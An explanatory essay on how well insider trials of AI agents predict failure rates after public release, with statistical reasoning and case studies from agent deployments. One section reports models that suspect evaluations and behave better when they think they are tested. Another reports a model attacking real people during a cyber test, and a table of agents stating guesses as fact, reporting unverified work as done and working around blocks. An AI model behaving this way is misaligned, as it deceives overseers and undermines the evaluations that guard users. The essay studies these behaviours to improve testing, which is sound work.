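The more valuable result was finding a fault in Salesforce's own documents. The agent drew on more than 1,000 internal articles, many of them outdated or overlapping. Employees had learned to ignore the bad ones, but the agent took everything literally and sometimes gave wrong answers. Salesforce archived hundreds of pages. Another company will get a different error rate because its documents are different, but they are probably messy too, so this finding carries over much better than the 97.7% figure does.

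The two .NET figures are for changes written by people, but they give a rough idea of how much familiarity helps. Outside contributors who cared enough to write a change for .NET still succeeded about 7 percentage points less often than Microsoft's staff. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of changes they attempted, or from reviewers' trust in their colleagues. Outsiders directing an agent might do worse for similar reasons, but they couldn't start one in this repository.

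Anthropic's data on outside Claude Code use averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it covers many people but reveals little about each. The staff transcripts come from one company at two points in time, so they can show how its habits changed. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The agent may have become more capable, or staff may have learned to give it fuller instructions and better-suited tasks. If the change came mostly from the staff, a company that bought the same agent would have to learn these skills itself.

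### Demonstrations at in-house hackathons

A hackathon demonstration is weaker evidence than any of this, even when the builders are just as skilled. The team that builds the agent also picks the task, rehearses it, runs it on the day and presents the result to colleagues. If an agent completes a task on 30% of its attempts, a team that tries up to five times and records the first success has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting a success to show the audience. That success shows that the agent can do the task, which may be valuable if everyone thought it impossible, but it is almost no evidence of how often the agent would do it for somebody else.

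Two episodes in Microsoft's account resemble a one-person hackathon, except that the work then went through normal review. In one, on a Saturday in October 2025, a .NET engineer at a children's birthday party used his phone to assign the agent more than 20 issues within an hour, picking ones that seemed clear and manageable. By evening he had reviewed 22 pull requests.

One of the agent's pull requests implemented a proposal in an issue to reject certain odd search patterns that the software had always accepted. The agent found the right places in the code, made clean edits and updated the tests to match. When the engineer read the altered tests, he realised that the old behaviour was deliberate, and he closed both the pull request and the issue. Someone who had only watched a demonstration of the new version would have had no reason to object.

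In January 2026 the same engineer opened nine requests from his phone during a flight. The team eventually merged seven, close to the six or so expected from the agent's average rate. The nine requests also gave his colleagues between five and nine hours of reviewing. A week later, three were still open, partly because the reviewers hadn't got to them.

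## How much does a clean insider trial prove about failure rates?

Suppose a company's own staff use a new shop agent for 600 sessions, and the agent never fails. A failure is a session in which the agent causes its owner a loss it should have avoided, such as by selling a metal cube below cost. In 480 of the sessions the staff really wanted a drink or a snack, and in the other 120 they were trying to trick the agent. The company now wants to tell the owner of a public shop how often the agent will fail there.

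The 600 sessions without a failure put an upper limit on the agent's failure rate, but they don't show that it never fails. How high that limit is depends on how the sessions came about and how closely they resemble sessions in the public shop.

### Looking for faults and measuring reliability

John Musa, who helped found software reliability engineering, decided what to test by using an operational profile, which lists a system's operations and the probability of each. Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* illustrates the method with a lightly disguised AT&T call-forwarding service. Fax calls made up 17% of the profile, so the testers gave them 85 of the 500 test cases, then chose at random among the kinds of fax call. When tests occur in the same proportions as real use, the failure rate in testing is a direct estimate of the failure rate in use.

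Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, distinguish debug testing, which looks for defects so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which assesses how reliable the software already is. Debug testers can ignore the operational profile and look wherever they expect trouble, but operational testers must select their tests at random from that profile.

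Whether debug testing improves a product more than imitating ordinary use depends on which faults each method finds. Suppose a debug testing team finds and fixes ten faults that would each have spoiled one session in a million, while a team imitating ordinary use finds and fixes one fault that would have spoiled one session in 500. The debug testing team has prevented 10 failures per million sessions, and the other team has prevented 2,000. *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, the conference version of Frankl and colleagues' paper, therefore compares methods by how reliable the software is after programmers have dealt with every failure the tests exposed.

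An office trial mixes debug testing with operational testing. The 120 playful sessions are debug testing by amateurs, who chose their tricks because they were funny or seemed likely to work. The 480 good-faith sessions are closer to operational testing, but they reflect how the office uses the agent. If the company reports "no failures in 600 sessions" as a reliability figure, it is treating all of them as operational testing for a shop whose usage nobody has sampled.

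Musa thought the probabilities were usually easy to find, since a company can take them from an earlier release or the product's business case. He also thought that even a profile with errors was far better than none. This is reasonable for fax calls, where a true share of 20% instead of 17% would hardly change the estimated failure rate. It is less reassuring for an agent that a few users want to rob, because mistaking a 1% share of hostile users for 0.1% can change the estimate a lot.

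### Six hundred sessions without a failure

Suppose the 600 sessions are a fair, independent sample of the sessions that matter. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of getting through all of them without failing is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰. At a true rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 55%, so a clean trial would be unremarkable. The chance falls to about 5% if the true rate is 0.5%.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate above which a clean trial would occur less than 5% of the time. By the rule of three, the bound after *n* clean sessions is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 600 clean sessions in this trial give a bound of about 0.5%, so a shop with 2,000 sessions a day could have up to ten failures daily and still be consistent with the trial. The company would need 30,000 clean sessions to lower the bound to one failure in 10,000,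 and no number would lower it to zero. Bertolino and Strigini point out in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that no testing procedure short of an exhaustive one can prove that a program has no faults.

The 600 sessions must all have tested the same agent. If the engineers rewrote its prompt after session 400, only the last 200 sessions are evidence about the version they want to sell, and the bound rises to 1.5%. The company also cannot start counting after the latest failure if it fixed nothing, because any agent that fails occasionally also has long runs of sessions without a failure.

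The rule also assumes that somebody noticed every failure. If the company would have recorded only half of them, the 600 sessions count as only 300 and the bound doubles to 1%. Half is plausible, given how often the ChatGPT users that Potts and Sudhof studied let a failure pass without comment. A shop can find unprofitable sales in its accounts, but the accounts won't show that a customer received the wrong item and didn't complain.

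Having several people score the logs helps with only part of this. If three raters agree that all 600 sessions were clean, they have shown that the scoring is consistent, but Caban warns that raters can agree perfectly about distorted input and so reliably measure the wrong thing. Caban also offers a rough model in which losses of valid signal at each stage of a test multiply. A test that loses 30% of the signal in its choice of tasks, 20% of what remains in its imitation of users and 25% of the rest in its scoring keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%. The percentages are only illustrative and Caban presents the model as a heuristic, but it suggests that careful scoring can't make up for test users who don't behave like real customers.

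### From the office's customers to the public's

The company knows that its staff are a poor sample of the public, so it calculates a separate bound for each group. The bound is 3/480 = 0.625% for good-faith users and 3/120 = 2.5% for playful users. The agent never failed with either group, so the bound for playful users is higher only because they had fewer sessions.

Suppose that 89% of sessions in the public shop will be with good-faith users, 10% with playful ones and 1% with hostile ones. The trial included no hostile users, so it is consistent with any failure rate for them, even 100%. Multiplying the upper bound on each group's failure rate by its share of sessions and adding the results gives a worst-case failure rate for the whole shop.

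| Kind of user | Clean sessions in the trial | Upper bound on failure rate | Share of public sessions | Contribution to the overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith | 480 | 0.625% | 89% | 0.56 percentage points |
| Playful | 120 | 2.5% | 10% | 0.25 percentage points |
| Hostile | 0 | 100% | 1% | 1.00 percentage point |
| All | 600 | | 100% | About 1.8% |

The overall bound is more than three times the company's initial 0.5%, and more than half of it comes from people who never took part in the trial.

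More insider sessions alone can't bring the bound below 1%. With 6,000 clean sessions in the same proportions, the contributions from good-faith and playful users would shrink to a tenth of their size, and the total would be about 1.08%. With six million, it would still be slightly above 1%. To get below 1%, the company needs evidence about hostile users, or evidence that they make up less than 1% of the public. If their true share were 0.1%, with good-faith users replacing the rest, the bound would fall to about 0.9% without any more sessions.

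The actual failure rate may well be below 100%, since most single attacks in the public competitions failed and a thief may well give up. But evidence for a lower figure would have to come from those competitions or other tests, because the office trial provides none. The calculation also counts every failure equally, although a successful thief may cost the owner far more than a colleague who persuades the agent to give away a bag of crisps.

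The bounds for good-faith and playful users each have up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could approach 10%. The two bounds therefore hold together with at least 90% confidence (0.95² = 90.25% if the groups are independent), and so does their sum of 1.8%. To guarantee 95% for the pair, the company can use a 97.5% bound for each group, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 3.7 and raises the total to about 2.0%.

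Adding the bounds is cautious because it assumes that the agent fails as often as possible with both groups at once. If it did, the trial would have stayed clean only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The worst combination that would still have given a clean trial a 5% chance is a failure rate of 0.625% with good-faith users and zero with playful ones. Treating the groups jointly therefore gives an upper bound of about 1.6% with 95% confidence, compared with 2.0% from adding the bounds. Hostile users account for one percentage point under either method.

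### Six hundred sessions, sixty people

The 600 sessions came from 60 employees, ten each. Someone who gives clear instructions in one session will probably do so in the next, so a tenth session with the same person adds less information than a first session with someone new.

Survey statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which runs from 0, if sessions with the same person are no more alike than any others, to 1, if they all turn out the same way. For a rare failure it has a simple meaning. If ρ is 0.2 and one of a person's sessions fails, any other session with that person has a chance of roughly 20% of failing too, however rare failures are among users in general. With *m* sessions per person, the effective number of independent sessions is

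*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) = 600 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 600 / 2.8 ≈ 214

The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/214, or about 1.4%, instead of 0.5%. If 48 of the employees were good-faith users and 12 were playful ones, the separate bounds become 1.75% and 7%, and the worst case for the public shop rises from 1.8% to about 3.3%.

The company would learn more by extending the trial to new people than by running more sessions with the same ones. Doubling it to 1,200 sessions with the same 60 people would give as much information as 250 independent sessions, hardly more than before. Recruiting another 60 people for ten sessions each would give as much as about 429. However many sessions the original 60 ran, they could never give more information than 60/0.2 = 300 independent sessions.

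The figure of 214 is only a rough guide. The formula comes from the variance of an average, and when a trial has no failures, some patterns of clustering with the same correlation can give somewhat better bounds. The company also can't estimate the correlation from a clean trial, because there are no failures to compare, so it would have to use an estimate from an earlier trial that had some.

All 60 employees also share a building, an employer and, if the shop takes orders in a common chat channel, a conversation. In the newsroom shop, one reporter's persistence made the goods free for everybody, so the sessions that followed were not independent trials of the agent. The formula can allow for clustering by office as well as by person, but only with data from several offices, because we can't estimate how much offices differ from just one.

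### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A clean trial is usually clean only of serious failures. Suppose the staff also kept a list of minor oddities, such as a receipt in the wrong language or a promise to deliver in person. After 300 sessions they had seen several types, six of them exactly once. Types that have appeared only once suggest that there are others which haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes this precise:

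chance that the next session shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of sessions

After 300 sessions this is 6/300 = 2%. Biologists use the same reasoning to judge how many species their traps have missed.

Now suppose the staff lose interest. Over the next 300 sessions they mostly buy crisps, and the few who still play tricks repeat old ones, so two of the six rare oddities recur and no new types appear. That leaves four types seen only once, and the estimate drops by two-thirds to 4/600, or about 0.7%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

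The estimate of about a 0.7% chance of a new type of failure may be right if session 601 is another bored colleague buying crisps. But it doesn't measure the chance for strangers, or for a new employee who arrives full of ideas. Attacks on Anthropic's office shop slowed after many months as staff lost interest, so a falling curve of new failures there would have been poor evidence that few remained. A developer could draw the curve separately for people in their first week of use. If newcomers still find new types of failure at the old rate, the earlier testers have run out of new things to try while undiscovered failures remain.

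Good–Turing bases its estimate on the number of failure types seen exactly once. A clean trial has no serious failure types seen once, so the estimate for serious failures is zero, which is bound to be too optimistic. The rule of three is more useful here because it gives the largest rate the trial could plausibly have missed.

### The assumption behind the reweighting

The table of good-faith, playful and hostile users changes the proportions of the groups but keeps each group's failure rate. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when such a step is legitimate, in their theory of transportability, which concerns carrying causal findings from one population to another. In their notation, the calculation is

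*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*)

Here *y* is a failure, *x* is the version of the agent, do(*x*) means the company sets the version itself, and *z* is the kind of user. *P* stands for probabilities in the trial and *P*\* for those in the public shop. The formula takes the failure rate for each kind of user from the trial and the mix of users from the shop.

Reweighting the trial results by kind of user is valid only if *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) is the same in the trial and after release, meaning that the agent fails equally often with a given kind of user in both settings. In Pearl and Bareinboim's method, the researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks each variable that might work differently in the new setting. The reweighting is sound if none of the marked differences can still affect the outcome once the version of the agent and the kind of user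 are fixed.

In the shop, several can, such as how clearly customers describe what they want and whether a bystander is there to correct the agent. The company can deal with some of these by adding detail to *z*, for example by separating users who know what the agent needs from users who don't. But each extra category leaves fewer sessions per category, which weakens the bound.

The model may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test than when it looks like real work.

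### How often do models suspect a test?

In a large share of evaluations by late 2026, recent models raised the possibility that they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In one of the institute's pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure comes from one test and doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated.

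Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it uses a stricter measure. In the company's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a connection between suspicion and a choice doesn't show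 what the model would have chosen without the suspicion.

It is unclear how realistic a test has to be to avoid this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The models could not reliably distinguish runs in the simulation's software from real deployment data. In another AISI study, which included Claude Mythos Preview, every model tested could reliably distinguish the evaluation scenarios from deployment data when prompted to.

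An office trial has real customers, goods and money, so it should look less like a test than most benchmarks do, but it may still not look like ordinary business. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from six groups of standard tests as tests, along with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In many of the mislabelled conversations, people were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. A colleague who asks a vending machine for tungsten to see what happens is trying out the agent in much the same way. The agent is therefore most likely to suspect a test in the 120 playful sessions, and the company may learn less from them about how it behaves with playful strangers than it would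 expect from that many sessions.

### Does the suspicion change what they do?

A model's belief that it is being tested sometimes changes its behaviour, and the effect can be large. In a 2025 study, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models not to act covertly, then edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove the idea that they were in a test. The forum digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* gives the results. More recently, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt of a task that invites cheating, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

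| Behaviour | More awareness of a test | Less awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, awareness removed from the reasoning | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Covert actions, awareness added to the reasoning | 18.6% | 24.5% |
| Cheating by Claude Fable 5.1 | 53% | 57% |
| Cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 | 7% | 34% |

In all four comparisons, the model behaved better when it had more reason to think somebody was testing it. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes similar evidence from an experiment on a model's internals. When Anthropic suppressed some internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. That intervention is imprecise and may have altered more than the model's suspicion. The Fable result comes from a single artificial task, and Peralice calls it tentative.

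Hsu and Arnesen's OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles on long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in production. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective improved its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect one made them substantially worse.

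The two sets of results may be compatible. Peralice's added line said that the agent was being tested and that the test measured behaviour, which strongly hints at the objective. If the agent's guess about the purpose is what matters, an agent in an office shop could err in either direction. It may be stricter than it would be with the public if it thinks the trial tests honesty, or give discounts it would refuse a stranger if it thinks the trial tests customer service. This is conjecture, since nobody has published such an experiment with a shop agent.

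However, an agent's failures in a trial are more reliable evidence than its successes. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same logic, a developer can't excuse an office agent's failures by saying it thought the trial was a game. Good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less credit, because the agent may have behaved well only because it thought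 it was being tested.

For the invented company, the size of the effect matters more than whether it exists. If the agent failed twice as often with the same kinds of user after release, the bounds for good-faith and playful users would double, and the total for the public shop would rise from 1.8% to about 2.6%. If it failed five times as often, roughly the ratio in peralice's test of Fable 5.2, the total would be about 5%. If Hsu and Arnesen's pattern held, the original bound would be too high. The company can't tell from the trial which of these applies. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that even indirect measures of evaluation awareness need to be validated with deployment data.

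### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model already in use can avoid some of these problems by sampling from its traffic. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with one OpenAI model, kept everything up to a randomly chosen user message, and had the next model write the reply. They used the rate of misbehavior in these replies as a forecast. The sampled conversations form an operational profile in Musa's sense, without anyone having to list the operations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.38% for real ones.

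The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real figures. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the method usually predicted the direction correctly. In the 13 such cases that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right in 12 and the prompts in 7. But over all 20 kinds, the method was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, mainly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

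The worst forecast was for how often the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and the real software around the model, and only a little from changes in what users were asking. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Both sets of conversations came from ordinary ChatGPT users a few months apart, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of people matters.

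The researchers left employee traffic out of these forecasts. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff in a separate experiment to predict how models would behave when staff used them. Forecasts based on public chats collected in 2023 and 2024, an older and less representative sample of outsiders, were surprisingly accurate. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent traffic.

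The invented company can't use this method for its first public shop because it has no earlier customer conversations to replay. The method also regenerates one reply at a time, so it would miss a newsroom coup that builds up over days. It can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing it. After a clean run, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to three per million, which is 30 times the true rate.

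## Which decisions can insider evidence support, and what must be added?

A company needs much less evidence to find out whether its agent can fail in a certain way than to estimate how often it will. In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended experiments with odd samples and artificial settings on similar grounds. He argued that many experimenters don't intend to predict life outside the laboratory. They may want to check whether a theory's prediction comes true in the laboratory, or to show that something can occur even if it rarely does. Critics who insist on external validity in such cases may dismiss good research.

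W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research*, a textbook extract, illustrates the point with Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. Few people ever face an authority figure who orders them to harm somebody, but the study still helps explain why people have obeyed such orders. The extract contrasts this with research on whether violent television makes children aggressive, which needs realistic programmes because the question is about real viewing.

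Some questions about agents, like Milgram's, are about whether something can happen at all. When the office shop's agent sold metal cubes below cost, it showed that an agent with that model and those tools could quote a price without looking up what it had paid. That conclusion doesn't require a representative sample of customers. One success can likewise show that an agent is capable of a task. Neither observation gives a rate, because a single failure or success could come from 20 sessions or from 20,000.

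Tests with a developer's own staff can also serve Mook's other use for artificial experiments, which is testing a theory. Suppose engineers think an agent sells at a loss because it can't see its costs. If they give it cost records and it still sells to colleagues below cost, their explanation is wrong or incomplete, regardless of who the customers are.

Claims that something can happen still need checking. A failure matters to a customer only if the customer's set-up allows it, and some of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* required an agent with unrestricted use of a computer's command line. A reported success needs a check on how much of the work was the agent's own. When Anthropic first used Claude Mythos Preview internally, several people said it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found the contributions were real but smaller than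 people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, because it had mainly checked claims of success.

### "It failed even with friends"

An agent that fails among friendly colleagues will probably fail among strangers too, if the colleagues made the task easier in every way that matters to the failure. Mook allowed for this kind of argument, noting that an artificial sample or setting can strengthen a generalisation. The procurement agent at Fortune lost track of orders from people who could message it at any time and were in no danger of losing money. It would probably have the same trouble in a busy office whose staff had no interest in the experiment.

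The argument doesn't hold when insiders cause the failure more often than customers would. The failure rate is *q* × *p*, where *q* is the share of sessions in which someone does something that can trigger the failure, and *p* is the chance that the agent then fails. In a hypothetical office test, staff ask for an undeserved discount in 40% of sessions and the agent grants a quarter of these requests, so it fails in 10% of sessions. In a public shop, perhaps 2% of customers would ask. The agent would still fail with some of them, as the argument predicts, but in only 1% of sessions, even if customers were twice as persuasive as the staff.

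A single incident can lead testers to overestimate one part of a risk and underestimate another. The office agent's onion contract probably made *q* look too high, because few shop customers would propose one, but a colleague intervened, so the test didn't show how badly it could have ended.

It is equally unsafe to assume that an agent which withstood mischievous staff will have no trouble with ordinary customers. Customers leave out details and accept wrong answers, which is a different problem from colleagues inventing company rules, so an agent could become very good at refusing requests for free tungsten and still send people the wrong parcel.

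### What an insider trial contributes to common claims

| Claim | What an insider trial contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| This failure can happen | One well-documented case is enough for that version and set-up | Whether the conditions arise after release, and how often |
| The agent can do this task | One success is enough if nobody did the hard part for it | The success rate, especially with vague requests |
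| Model A beats model B | Good evidence of direction if the developer assigned the models at random | The size of the advantage among outsiders and on their tasks |
| A fix worked | Good evidence if the fault doesn't depend on who the user is | Fresh attempts by people who haven't lost interest |
| The failure rate is below *x* | An upper limit for users who behave like the staff | The public's mix of users, and tests with hostile ones |
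| The business is profitable | Real accounts for this set of customers | Demand from strangers, and the full cost of staff, rent and computing |
| The agent is safe to release | Reasons to stop, and a list of faults to repair | Tests by attackers and ordinary users, monitoring, and a decision about how much harm is acceptable |

Project Deal, for example, supports the claim that one model beats another. To show that a fix worked, evaluators need to count attempts as well as failures. When discounts fell at the office shop, there was no count of attempts.

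Insider evidence is a stronger basis for stopping a release than for approving one. One colleague who empties the till with a forged letter is enough reason to wait, but a professional might still succeed where a hundred colleagues failed. However, a developer that stops a release after every failure in office tests will also hold back agents over tricks that customers would almost never try. For a snack kiosk, it may be reasonable to set a spending limit and accept the loss of a few sandwiches, but an agent that pays invoices needs outside tests before anybody relies on it.

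### Staff opinions about a danger threshold

Developers also use insider evidence for decisions with far higher stakes than those about a shop. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for models that automate AI research. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In June 2026, Anthropic said a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

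In April 2026, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the software around it. Respondents said its weaknesses included managing week-long ambiguous tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. Anthropic did not hold follow-up discussions with participants, but suspected that these would have lowered the numbers, as they had for the previous model. A company that holds such discussions should include people who said no, because questioning only those who said yes can only lower the count.

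A separate staff survey asked how much more productive people were with the model than with no AI. The geometric mean, an average that limits the influence of very high answers, was about 4. Anthropic did not give the number of respondents alongside this figure. It estimated that the gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of less than 2, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It thought that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

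This reasoning does not depend heavily on the survey's accuracy. Suppose the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain in productivity would double the pace. The exponent is then ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19, and a fourfold gain multiplies the pace by 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3. If staff overestimated the gain and it was really twofold, the multiplier would be about 1.14, so their error would make the model look closer to the threshold than it was. The result depends far more on the exponent, which comes from Anthropic's estimates of how progress depends on research output.

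Anthropic based the decision mainly on its experience of using the model for daily work, rather than on either survey. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, judged that experience by talking to employees and observing their research. The company said it relied on judgement because its automated research tasks had become too easy to show that a model fell short, and because it thought the remaining weaknesses appeared mostly in work that is hard to specify and score. It conceded that the basis for such a judgement is "inherently difficult" to make clear to others.

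Anthropic's researchers are better placed than outsiders to judge whether a model can do their work, so the usual objection to insiders is weaker for this question than for any other in agent testing. But staff still have an interest in the answer. They may overrate a model they helped build or underrate one that threatens their jobs, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer the conclusion that it is below the threshold. People who made an important advance also have a reason to see it as their own work. Anthropic interviewed such people to establish that the advances behind Mythos Preview owed little to AI. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, though they were also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. The company gave outside reviewers more detail.

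### From opinions to work records

For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic published examples from 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version. Claude searched the transcripts for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. It then grouped them:

| Problem | Cases in 886 uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
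| Worked around a block | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an instruction or a required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one case, the model told an engineer that a software release looked healthy while 77,000 errors accumulated of a kind it hadn't searched for. In another, it said it had verified a revenue report "end-to-end" but hadn't run it, and the report failed as soon as the user tried it.

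These examples are a sensible use of Mook's argument. The claim that a model can replace every researcher is so broad that a handful of well-documented failures is strong evidence against it. The counts also give a rough failure rate, and the sample comes from the setting the decision is about. But human engineers also guess and forget to run their code, so the rates would be more informative if they were compared with results from the same search on human work. Claude may also overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

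When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it cited no new staff survey and still relied most on daily use. It supplemented this with CoBench, an internal test in which a model sees the company's systems as they were at a past moment and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. CoBench uses real in-house problems and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, but it covers only diagnosis. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

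The September assessment also included findings from METR, the non-profit that ran the study of experienced developers. METR suspected that staff had overestimated their productivity gains from Mythos Preview. It agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR ran a few tests of its own but also relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, so its view was only partly independent of insiders.

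### METR's longer look inside Anthropic

In a separate project between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

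If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, a doubling of the pace means that AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just under the twofold mark that Anthropic had used in September. But the same calculation gives about 1.1 at the low end of METR's range and 2.5 at the high end, so Anthropic could have been on either side of the mark. The decision then depends on how a company treats uncertainty. If the threshold is meant as an early warning, it makes sense to act when a crossing is plausible.

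In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, bluntly calls such assessments "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), because, he says, Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He concedes that most of the decisions are good, and he agreed with the company about biological weapons. But he objected when Anthropic again decided in November that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for AI research, only days after METR's findings. Anthropic's argument from September, that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump in capability and later models had improved at the old rate, partly answers this objection.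 But Anthropic also admitted that its indicators lag, so it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration.

Readers can't resolve this dispute from the published evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious reason, particularly if the danger is that AI development moves too fast. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence from insiders, and METR says that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

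### Paid outsiders and testers with something to gain

The simplest addition to a trial with the developer's own staff is to also pay people with no ties to the company to test the agent. They have no colleagues to please and don't share the staff's in-jokes. But they are still volunteers who know they are in a test, and a flat fee gives them little reason to care whether the agent orders the right thing.

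Outside testers also need to differ in skill. In Anthropic's tests of whether Mythos 5.1 could help to develop biological weapons, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Anthropic used outside specialists and, for the first time, its own science fellows. The fellows found that they needed their expertise to ask useful questions. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it zero. A developer that hires only one outside expert could therefore get a very different result depending on whom it chooses.

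Paying testers according to the outcome makes them behave more like people with something at stake. A shop could give some testers $30 for a list of purchases and let them keep the change, so an overcharge costs them money. It could offer other testers half the value of anything they persuade the agent to give away. Together these groups would test whether the agent can serve people who care about price and resist people who want to cheat it.

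Rewarding testers for stealing from the agent costs little if the agent only manages snacks. If it controls a company's bank account, a $200 reward won't attract the effort that $200,000 would. The developer also has to authorize the attempts, set limits and keep other customers' data out of reach, which makes the test safer than a real theft. Testers will look for the failures that earn a reward, so somebody still needs to watch for failures that nobody thought to reward.

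### Staged release

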